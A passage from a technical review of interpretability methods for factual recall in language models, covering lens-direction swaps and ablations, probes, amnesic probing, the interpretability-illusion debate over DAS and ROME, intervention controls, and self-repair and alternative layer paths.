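The same swap can change one use of a fact and leave another alone. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and swapped the language's direction for another across the tokens of the question. These were the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped Spanish for French:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
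|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally clearly in all the tasks, so reading the activations would not have predicted which answers would change. Someone who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the swap had failed.

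Even a small difference in the question can change the effect of an intervention. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. The researchers removed the direction for the implied concept from layers 38 to 54. The model could still name the country, but when asked for a country the sentence was not describing, it wrongly gave the implied one about five times as often as before. Removing the direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to name the implied country, whichever question they asked.

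Gurnee and colleagues then removed lens directions more broadly. At each token, they deleted the ten most active directions across a band of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most probable outputs. As a positive control, they checked that this impaired the model's answers to two-step questions, and accuracy fell almost to zero with the widest band.

The same ablation had almost no effect on scores for multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding answers in a supplied passage, classifying sentiment, picking the odd one out or judging whether sentences were grammatical. The ablated model scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. It also scored well below the intact model on TriviaQA, which consists of general-knowledge questions with no answer options.

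The TriviaQA result seems to conflict with the researchers' summary of their findings. The paper lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need these directions, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve them. These claims may be compatible with the result, because multiple-choice questions let the model recognise an answer instead of producing one, and many trivia questions describe a person or place without naming it, which adds a step. But the ablation also damaged other tasks that required free writing, so the fall in the TriviaQA score may have less to do with facts than with producing an answer. The evidence doesn't justify saying that factual recall in general survives the ablation.

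The swaps changed the model's answers about simple facts such as the capital of France. This is compatible with the model being able to recall such facts without the lens directions, because a swap inserts specific wrong information that later layers may use, whereas an ablation removes information that they may be able to get elsewhere.

### One shared representation or several

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the lens directions as part of a shared workspace, a small set of representations that many later computations can use. They take the idea from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. On this interpretation, the model uses the same representation of a country to answer questions about its capital, language and continent. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy for each kind of question, a swap would have changed at most one answer.

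The results show that one intervention can change many related answers consistently, but not that those answers share a single source. The lens averages effects over many contexts, so a single direction could combine several representations that the model uses separately. The researchers also applied the swap at every token and across many layers, which could alter several copies at once or an earlier representation from which the model makes them. To show a single source, they would need to swap at one token and a few layers and check whether the related answers still changed together.

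The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name. It has a direction for the first fragment of "Tchaikovsky" but not for the whole name. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the directions for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" can't change that answer. The researchers built directions for whole words from the average activations just before each word would appear. Swapping those directions changed the answer to "German". A swap may therefore fail only because the direction matches the concept poorly.

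### Replications on open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on them. The strongest replication, in Wang and Reid's *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, and intervened in layers 24 to 48, roughly 38 to 75% of the way through. The swap succeeded in 42% of 192 trials, close to the original 40%. On two-step questions it succeeded 52% of the time, just below the original range of 54 to 70%. This may be partly because the model answered only 63% of these questions correctly without any intervention.

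They also removed the direction for the concept in the prompt, after which 72% of Qwen's previously correct answers were still correct. Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed no answers, so the effect was specific to the concept.

Wang and Reid applied the same tests to looped models, which pass the activations through the same layers several times. Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, runs through its 48 layers four times. Swapping a concept throughout the second, third and fourth passes succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for swapping it only in the second pass. In failed trials, the new answer typically ranked seventh by the end of the second pass but had dropped to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original had returned to first, because the later passes recomputed it from the prompt. Testing whether a change lasts in a looped model therefore requires checking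 several later points as well as the layer just after the swap.

*JLence*, a smaller replication by one person, includes the question about Germany. The France-to-China swap changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, it also cut the probability of "Berlin" as Germany's capital from 0.48 to 0.008. In the larger model, the answer about Germany did not change, and the probability of "Beijing" was about 0.005.

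Results from a third model, Gemma 2 9B, contradict the idea that larger models keep countries more separate. The swap raised the probability of "Asia" as France's continent to 0.96, but it also made the model give "Beijing" as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 0.72. The directions for European countries probably overlap, so an activation for Germany contains a good deal of the direction for France, which the swap replaces with the direction for China. Without the question about Germany, this swap would have looked like the most successful of the three.

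*JLence* did not reproduce the contrast between tasks that an intervention affects and tasks it doesn't. In Gemma 2 9B, swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the language, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. Removing a fixed set of lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing random directions reduced it by 31.8%, nearly as much. The models are probably much smaller than Anthropic's, and the ablation used a cruder procedure, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The evidence that a swap can leave routine uses of a fact unchanged still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

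According to another report, the lens fails on the two smallest GPT-2 models, where it predicted upcoming words less well than the logit lens at nearly every layer. The report didn't test swaps, and its result is weak evidence about them. Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word through most of Sonnet 4.5, but swaps worked better along their lens's directions than along the logit lens's.

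## When an effect misleads about the layer

A researcher may be able to read a fact from a layer, or change one answer by changing the layer, even when that layer plays little part in recalling the fact.

### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe gives each activation h a score, w · h + b, and a function such as the sigmoid turns the score into a probability. To predict whether a landmark is in Europe, a researcher trains w and b on activations for landmarks with known locations.

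A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising labels during training. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on a few hundred landmarks has enough parameters to memorise the right label for each. It will then do well on test prompts that name the same landmarks in new sentences, even if the vectors encode only the names.

A control task can detect this memorisation. The researcher gives each landmark a random label, uses that label for all the landmark's prompts, and trains an identical probe on the random labels. If the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, most of its accuracy probably comes from memorised names. Another safeguard is to test on landmarks the probe wasn't trained on, because nothing in a new landmark's vector can predict a random label.

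The logit lens needs no training. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) puts it in the same framework as the probe. A probe has one trained direction, while the logit lens has one per vocabulary token, taken from the matrix that produces the model's final scores. A variant called the tuned lens adds a trained transformation at each layer, since vectors in the middle of the network may use a different format from those at the end.

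Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may not use the information these methods can read. For example, the methods may read the country from the vector for a Japanese novelist's name because of how the name is spelled, while the model gets its answer from something else it has learned about the novelist.

### Removing what a probe can read

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*, tests for use by deleting the readable property.

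1. Train a linear probe for the property and scale its direction w to length one.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: new h = h − (w · h)w.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.
4. Let the rest of the model run on the reduced activations and measure its behaviour again.

Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used that property to make predictions.

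Deleting many directions can hurt a model regardless of what they encode, so the researcher also has to delete the same number of random directions for comparison. The deletion can also remove correlated information. For example, deleting information about a landmark's city will probably delete much of the information about its country. Because the procedure only prevents linear probes from recovering the property, later layers, which are nonlinear, may still recover it. An unchanged answer is therefore good but incomplete evidence that the answer didn't depend on the property.

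### Readable authority with little effect

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) measured readability and causal effect for the same direction. Their prompts made a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and presented it either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Models followed the claim more often when it sounded authoritative. To find a direction for authority, they subtracted the average activation for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones. They used only prompts whose claim was true, so that the direction would not simply encode a choice between two answers.

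In one test, researchers learned the authority direction from questions about states and applied it to questions about countries, then did the reverse. The direction ranked the high-authority prompt above the low-authority one in at least 99.5% of pairs. The difference in wording also changed how often the model followed the claim, by 45 percentage points for countries and 49 for states. But when the researchers swapped the two prompts' amounts of the authority direction at one layer, the largest effect at any of the 28 layers was 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

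The small effects for states and countries could come from using a direction learned from another subject at only one layer. Shih and colleagues leave that possibility open, so the results don't show that the model ignores the direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, exchanging the amounts at eight layers in the same run closed 68% of the authority gap on questions about colours. The score adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and the average swap moved the answers about a third of the way. Directions also transferred poorly between subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for one learned from materials.

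They also steered the model by adding the direction instead of swapping natural amounts of it. At layer 21, adding four times the average difference between high and low authority raised the share of low-authority claims that Qwen followed from 14% to 76%, so the direction can control the answer. The swaps are better evidence of how much it normally affects the answer, because they insert only values that occur in real prompts.

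### Answers that appear late and subjects that are ready early

Readings and interventions can also seem to contradict each other about depth. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the first token of the correct answer enters the model's top ten predictions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer's first token did not enter the top ten before the last layer in 85.9% of cases. Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end of the network. But Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's vector is usually ready by the early-to-middle layers. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

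| | Gao | Hochman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | Where the model predicts the answer | The subject |
| Method | Convert the vector into vocabulary scores | Freeze the vector and let the rest of the model run |
| Facts | All 817 TruthfulQA questions | 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly |
| Result | 71.0% of answers outside the top ten until the last layer | Vector sufficient after layer 4.6 on average |

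Both results can be true because, when a researcher freezes the Space Needle's vector after layer 5, the vector at the final token still passes through the remaining layers. Attention might not extract "Seattle" from the frozen vector until layer 20, and the logit lens could not show the word at the final token before then. The lens also misses information that does not yet point towards the output word, even though later layers can use it.

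"Sufficient" must be qualified too. Hochman and colleagues also put the frozen vector only into the layers above the point where it became sufficient, and gave the earlier layers activations from a different subject. Llama then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen3 8B in 56.1%. In many cases the answer therefore also depended on the subject's earlier vectors, perhaps because information from them had already moved to other tokens.

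The late figures are weaker evidence about recall than they seem. Gao assigns an answer to the last layer if it never entered the top ten in an earlier layer, even if the model never gives that answer. Qwen answered only 22% of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form, so many of the "late" answers may be ones it would never have given. Others may be sentences it would have started with a different word.

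The tuned lens gave almost the same share of late answers, 85.7%, which Gao takes as evidence that the logit lens wasn't at fault. But the reported averages imply that the two lenses disagree about the other answers. If 85.7% of answers have layer 28 as their first layer and the overall average is 25.1, the rest must average

(25.1 − 0.857 × 28) / 0.143 ≈ 8

The same calculation for the logit lens gives about layer 23. When an answer did appear early, the choice of lens changed the layer where it appeared by about 15 layers.

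*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives some independent support for late readability. It applied the logit lens to questions about capitals and compared two specified answers, one from the model's memory and one from the prompt. The model's preference between them became readable mainly in the late layers. To locate recall itself, researchers would need to apply the lens and the freezing test at both token positions, using the same known facts.

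### The best edit at a random location

Interventions avoid the problem of detecting information the model doesn't use, but a successful one can still suggest the wrong location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness instead of individual facts. They selected the 16 of Alpaca 7B's 1,024 attention heads where a probe best distinguished true from false answers.

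They first followed an existing method, adding to each selected head the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. They scored the model's answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, since a model could avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. The selected heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This would usually count as strong evidence that those heads control truthfulness.

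But the comparison favoured the selected heads, because the method calculates its edits from the same activations that the probes use, so a head with low probe accuracy tends to get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to make the true ones more probable. Training the edit at the selected heads worked about as well as training it across all the heads, and training it at random heads often worked just as well.

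They then trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five matched the result of training across all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion held throughout the model, about 210 heads would work equally well.

Each single-head edit wrote its change through one head, but the strength of the change could depend on the output of every head in that layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour that may be changeable in many places, so the proportion could be lower for a single fact. Even so, the experiment shows that a search can find an effective edit at a location nobody had reason to think was special. ROME's near-uniform success across GPT-J's layers suggests a similar problem for individual facts.

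### A direction that opens an unused route

A search within one layer can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how changing an activation along a single direction can produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate it with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

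hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant, and only the third carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher copies activations from a run with input 5. Copying only the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Now suppose the researcher instead copies along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

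0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The result is the same, although the researcher did not intervene on the unit that carries the signal. The disconnected unit differed between the runs, and the dormant unit turned that difference into a change in the output.

In the smaller GPT-2 model, an MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. The researchers studied the task with John and Mary, in which the position of the names helps determine the answer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying activations along it produces the desired answer. The table gives the share of the original logit difference that each intervention removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name became more probable on average.

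| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the MLP's whole vector slightly strengthened the original answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. For that direction, the researchers counted a part as disconnected if the three heads that copy the name couldn't read it. They also found an effective direction in the MLP's activations after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the direction represents something the MLP learned.

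For facts, they trained a separate direction in GPT-2 XL for each pair of prompts. One direction, for example, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions often worked, but failed when their disconnected parts were removed. Copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

### The link to rank-one edits

A rank-one edit such as ROME can use the same kind of route. If k is the MLP's key and W is its second matrix, the two interventions add these vectors to the MLP's output:

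edit: Λ × ((C⁻¹k\*) · k)

copying along direction d: Wd × (d · k from the other prompt − d · k)

A ROME edit and copying along a direction d each add a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the key. Makelov and colleagues closely matched many ROME edits with a more flexible version of copying, in which d can have any length and the value from the other prompt is zero. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions had very similar effects. Removing the disconnected part of d reduced the rewrite score to less than 0.001. Makelov and colleagues also showed the converse: for each direction that changes a fact, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at that token.

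ROME can therefore install "Paris" in an MLP that plays no part in recalling the Space Needle's city. This would help explain why editing success was so weakly related to tracing effects in GPT-J. It is fine for an editing method to use a dormant route, because an edit is meant to change the model.

### Replies to the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network's representations are really arranged. They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. For example, in the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part from the third unit's direction cuts the effect of copying from 4 to 0.8.

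That calculation leaves the rest of the direction shorter than one unit. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect of 4, but it does the same for the misleading direction. This small network therefore can't show whether the test works, because it has only one output and so only one direction that isn't disconnected.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only return the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many facts and testing on new ones. Their objection makes the experiment weaker evidence about properly used DAS. It weakens the argument about ROME less, because ROME also fits each edit to a single fact.

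In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a more general check, comparing the effect of copying along the learned direction with the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the answer in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by 4, along (1, −1, 0)/√2 by −4, and copying the third unit changes it by 4. Copying along the misleading direction changes the output because it leaves out the part that normally cancels that direction's effect.

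On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score for DAS was two to three times that of copying the whole vector. Much of an excess like this can come from standard training, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. An excess is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates the fact especially well, though the direction may still be meaningful, since a model may contain real components that oppose each other.

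### When the window includes the answer itself

Replacing the final token's vector after the last layer is certain to work, as it is in causal tracing. If the new vector at "of" comes from the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model will give exactly the probabilities it gave for the Eiffel Tower. The same would happen with any two prompts, so this is not evidence of where the model recalls facts.

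Intervening on several layers at once can hide which layer produced the effect. In a 32-layer model numbered from 0, replacing the whole vector at "of" in layers 24 to 31 has exactly the same effect as replacing it in layer 31 alone, because the last replacement overwrites the results of the earlier ones. Adding a direction for "Paris" near the model's last layer can have a similar, though less exact, effect by raising that word's score directly.

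Other complete replacements are just as uninformative. Replacing all the subject's starting vectors amounts to typing a different subject. If two prompts have the same length, replacing every token's vector after any one layer with its counterpart from the other prompt also has the full effect, so a sweep across layers would give every layer the same score.

A researcher can avoid the problem at the final token by ending the window earlier and reporting the last layer separately. Copying from a prompt with a different relation also helps. For example, the original prompt might ask for the Space Needle's country, while the copied vector comes from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city. The answer should become "France" if the copy transfers only the subject, and "Seattle" if it transfers only the relation. "Paris" means that the copy transferred either both or the finished answer.

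### Controls for a successful intervention

These four controls address different reasons why an intervention on a layer might change the answer without showing that the model uses that layer to recall the fact.

| Control | Rival explanation that it can remove |
|---|---|
| Change the activation by an equal amount in random directions | Any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer |
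| Test unrelated facts | The intervention affects answers in general or favours one word |
| Search other layers with equal effort | The search could have found a successful intervention almost anywhere |
| Check that longer output is still fluent | The intervention damaged the model |

A random control has to change the activation by as much as the learned direction does, and using direction vectors of equal length does not ensure this. In a vector with 4,096 entries, the difference between two activations typically has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction. Swapping the activations' components along that direction therefore changes almost nothing, so the control will pass regardless of what the learned direction represents. The researcher can scale up the random change or choose a control direction along which real activations vary more.

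Shih and colleagues built control directions by taking the difference between two real activations and removing the part that lay along the authority direction. On the colour questions, the authority direction had 18 times the effect of the strongest control in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Exchanging a second direction in Qwen, as well as the first, raised the average effect of a swap from 33% to 69% of the authority gap, but directions built from shuffled authority labels had at least as large an effect in all 99 attempts. The second direction did influence the answers, but there was no good evidence that it represented authority.

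Unrelated facts should be similar to the target, like the question about Germany in the tests that swapped France for China. Checking several possible answers also helps rule out a bias towards one word. When Shih and colleagues steered Qwen towards the claims in its prompts, the claimed colour gained more than the other eleven in 76% of examples, a result that a fixed preference for purple could not have produced.

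Equal search effort requires the same precautions as a layer sweep, plus a test on new facts. Wang and Veitch would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had stopped after their first comparison.

A researcher who checks only a single-token answer can't see damage like that in the edited model that named Röntgen correctly and then kept repeating his name. Bhalla and colleagues tested interventions meant to make models write about topics such as coffee or chess, and had another language model rate the text for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. For a factual test, the researcher can let the model continue for several sentences, have the text rated in the same way, and compare the ratings with those for the unchanged model. Perplexity, which measures how predictable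 the text is to another model, isn't enough for this check because repetitive text can be highly predictable.

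## When nothing changes because other layers supply the fact

If a researcher disables a layer and the model still answers "Seattle", the layer may have played no part in the answer. Or the layer may normally contribute, and other components compensate when it is disabled. This self-repair can make an important layer look irrelevant.

### Direct and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured self-repair on 1,209 CounterFact prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer.

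The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit at the final token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could convert one layer's output into vocabulary scores separately, holding the final normalisation fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recomputed the later layers. They used 15 replacement prompts for each test.

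If the later layers did not respond, the logit would fall by the layer's direct effect. If they relied on the layer, it would fall further. For most prompts and layers it fell by less, and the difference measures the compensation:

compensation = change in the logit − change in the layer's direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

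In the middle layers of Chinchilla, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of it came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less. Compensation was fairly predictable at some depths. At attention layer 23, a linear function of the direct effect explained 92% of its variance.

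If other layers make up for 70% of a removed layer's effect, the removal should still be detectable. For example, if the layer's direct effect on the logit is 2, removing it lowers the logit by about 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point in more general terms. The drop would usually show up in the logit difference, but it would often leave the top-1 prediction unchanged.

The 70% figure is an average, so it can't be used to correct the result for a single fact. When Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models on ordinary text, the compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the removed head.

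The method also works only at the final token. A layer's output at an earlier token such as "le" can reach the prediction only through attention, so its direct effect on the answer is zero by definition. Measuring compensation in the first stage of recall, when attributes accumulate in the subject's vector, requires other methods.

### Spares and counterweights

Compensation does not always mean that another component supplies the fact. In two invented models, component A adds 5 to the answer's logit, and everything other than A and a component B adds 3. In the first model, B is a spare that adds 4 only when A is missing. In the second, B is a counterweight that subtracts 4 only when A is active.

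| Intervention | Logit with a spare | Logit with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 0 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 4 + 3 = 4 |
| Remove A | 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Remove A and B | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original output | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 − 4 + 3 = −1 |

Removing A lowers the logit by only 1 in either model, although A's direct effect is 5. Removing both components lowers the logit by 5 if B is a spare, but by only 1 if B is a counterweight. Removing A while holding B at its original output lowers the logit by 5 in both models, which shows that B compensates for A's removal but not whether B is a spare or a counterweight.

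Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally the release of a counterweight that was already active. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, using facts from Meng and colleagues and false versions of those facts. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons' values step by step from those on one statement towards those on its opposite, and measured how 81 later components responded.

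A spare's response should stay flat and then rise when it switches on, whereas a counterweight's response should be proportional to the change. The responses of 68 of the 81 components fitted a sloping line, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths that the researchers had not used to fit them. This is good evidence for counterweights in true-or-false judgements, but the researchers selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and did not test a model's recall of an object such as "Seattle".

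Other evidence suggests that both kinds of compensation exist in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, and the heads that suppress the copied answer almost stopped suppressing it. When the researchers blocked only the removed heads' direct input to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still suppressed the answer less, but the backup heads' response did not grow. The backup heads were therefore responding to something other than the loss of that input.

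Some apparent repair involves no reaction from any component. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the last vector by a measure of its size. Removing a component often makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit changes by

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

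The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest, though they consider the figure rough. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change the vector's size the most, which is another reason to use values from real prompts. In the true-or-false experiments, which used such values, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

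### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Compensation can also begin in the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

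In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before it entered the next layer. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer could push in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that complete removal puts the model in an unnatural state and that this last effect may have a separate cause.

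GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this cancellation. A layer's effect in GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of disabling the layer at the same relative depth in a newer model.

### Searching for the layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues looked for a counterpart to self-repair at the subject's tokens, namely different sets of layers that can each prepare the subject's vector for the same answer. They call each set a path. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

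1. **Lock the subject.** The researchers freeze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" by copying them from one layer into all higher layers. In the example, layer 9 is the earliest at which the model still answers "German".
2. **Isolate a path.** They choose some layers and give the first one Merkel's starting vectors. Each later layer in the path receives the output of the one before it. Any layer they skip receives activations from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the answer is "English".
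3. **Search greedily.** Beginning with the starting vectors, they find the highest layer they can jump to without losing the answer. They then repeat the search from that layer's output.

In the example, jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English". Layer 4 is the highest layer that works, so it becomes the first layer in the path. From there, the furthest successful jump is to layer 8. The search stops when it reaches layer 9, or earlier if locking the subject after the latest layer produces "German".

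Using Gates's activations makes this a demanding test, because later tokens that attend to the subject in a skipped layer receive information about the wrong person. The skipped layers therefore can't supply the answer.

The researchers looked for an alternative path by repeating the search without requiring it to finish by layer 9. They tested 2,000 facts in each model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
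|---|---|---|
| Average layer by which the subject is ready | 4.6 of 32 | 8.0 of 36 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped in the main path | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer by which the alternative makes the subject ready | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average number of layers skipped in the alternative | 6.5 | 10.4 |

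Most facts needed several layers, so disabling one layer in the main path could affect recall even if that layer doesn't store the fact. It might only convert the subject's vector into a form that a later layer can use. The evidence that main paths skip layers is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama, where two thirds of main paths skip none.

The researchers confirmed that the answer depended on what each path had produced. After a path finished, they replaced the subject's vectors in the higher layers with the other subject's. The model then stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases for main paths and about 95% for alternative paths.

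Many paths also needed some of their layers to send information about the subject to later tokens before the path was complete. In Llama, 50.1% of main paths needed this transfer, compared with 63.8% in Qwen, as did more than 80% of alternative paths in both models. About 15% of paths needed it as early as layer 0, where the researchers did not expect the model to have computed the answer. Disabling a layer can therefore interrupt this transfer as well as change the subject's own vector.

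Some paths were partly interchangeable. For about a third of facts, the researchers could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

### Whether the model uses the alternatives

A greedy search can miss paths that begin with a shorter jump, and the researchers ran it with only two upper limits, so they treat their count of alternative paths as a minimum. They leave open whether the model ever uses the deeper paths without intervention or they are left over from training.

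The alternatives require an unusual input, because the search can feed a vector from an early layer straight into a much later one, skipping the changes that the layers in between would make in an ordinary run. The experiment shows that later layers can prepare the answer under these conditions, but not that they do so whenever an early layer fails.

The depth of the alternatives also depends on the method. In a second version of the test, the researchers gave skipped layers a frozen copy of Merkel's vector instead of Gates's activations. The main paths hardly changed, but the alternatives finished at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama, and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that conflicting information about Gates makes the model prepare the answer in earlier layers.

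Redundancy may be more common for low-confidence answers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups on natural-language questions. Often, more than one subset could produce a low-confidence answer on its own, but this was less common for high-confidence answers. Splitting the 2,000 facts by answer probability would show whether the same holds for paths through layers.

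Sometimes a search finds no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. After removing the connections that accounted for the behaviour, the researchers searched the remaining network for a replacement. The best candidate reproduced less than 0.05% of the original behaviour. Animacy is not factual recall, but the result is a reason to test for a backup before using one to explain an unchanged answer.

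### Single neurons that give access to a subject

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report results in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that seem to suggest the opposite. They looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one subject, such as a person or place. For each of 200 popular subjects, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", then selected the neuron with the strongest and most consistent response at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

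The researchers first tried to suppress what the model knew about each subject. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced their measure of recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 subjects, 131 neurons passed this kind of test.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 gives weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron than it seems to, because it replaces the neuron's contribution with one three times as large in the opposite direction. That could overwhelm other sources of the same information. Setting the activation to its average over other subjects would be a better test.

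In the second test, the researchers tried to restore the model's knowledge of a subject without naming it. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at X to an average over subjects, and activated the neuron chosen for that subject. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with another subject's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. The researchers chose the best activation strength separately for each subject, which probably inflates the success rate somewhat, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

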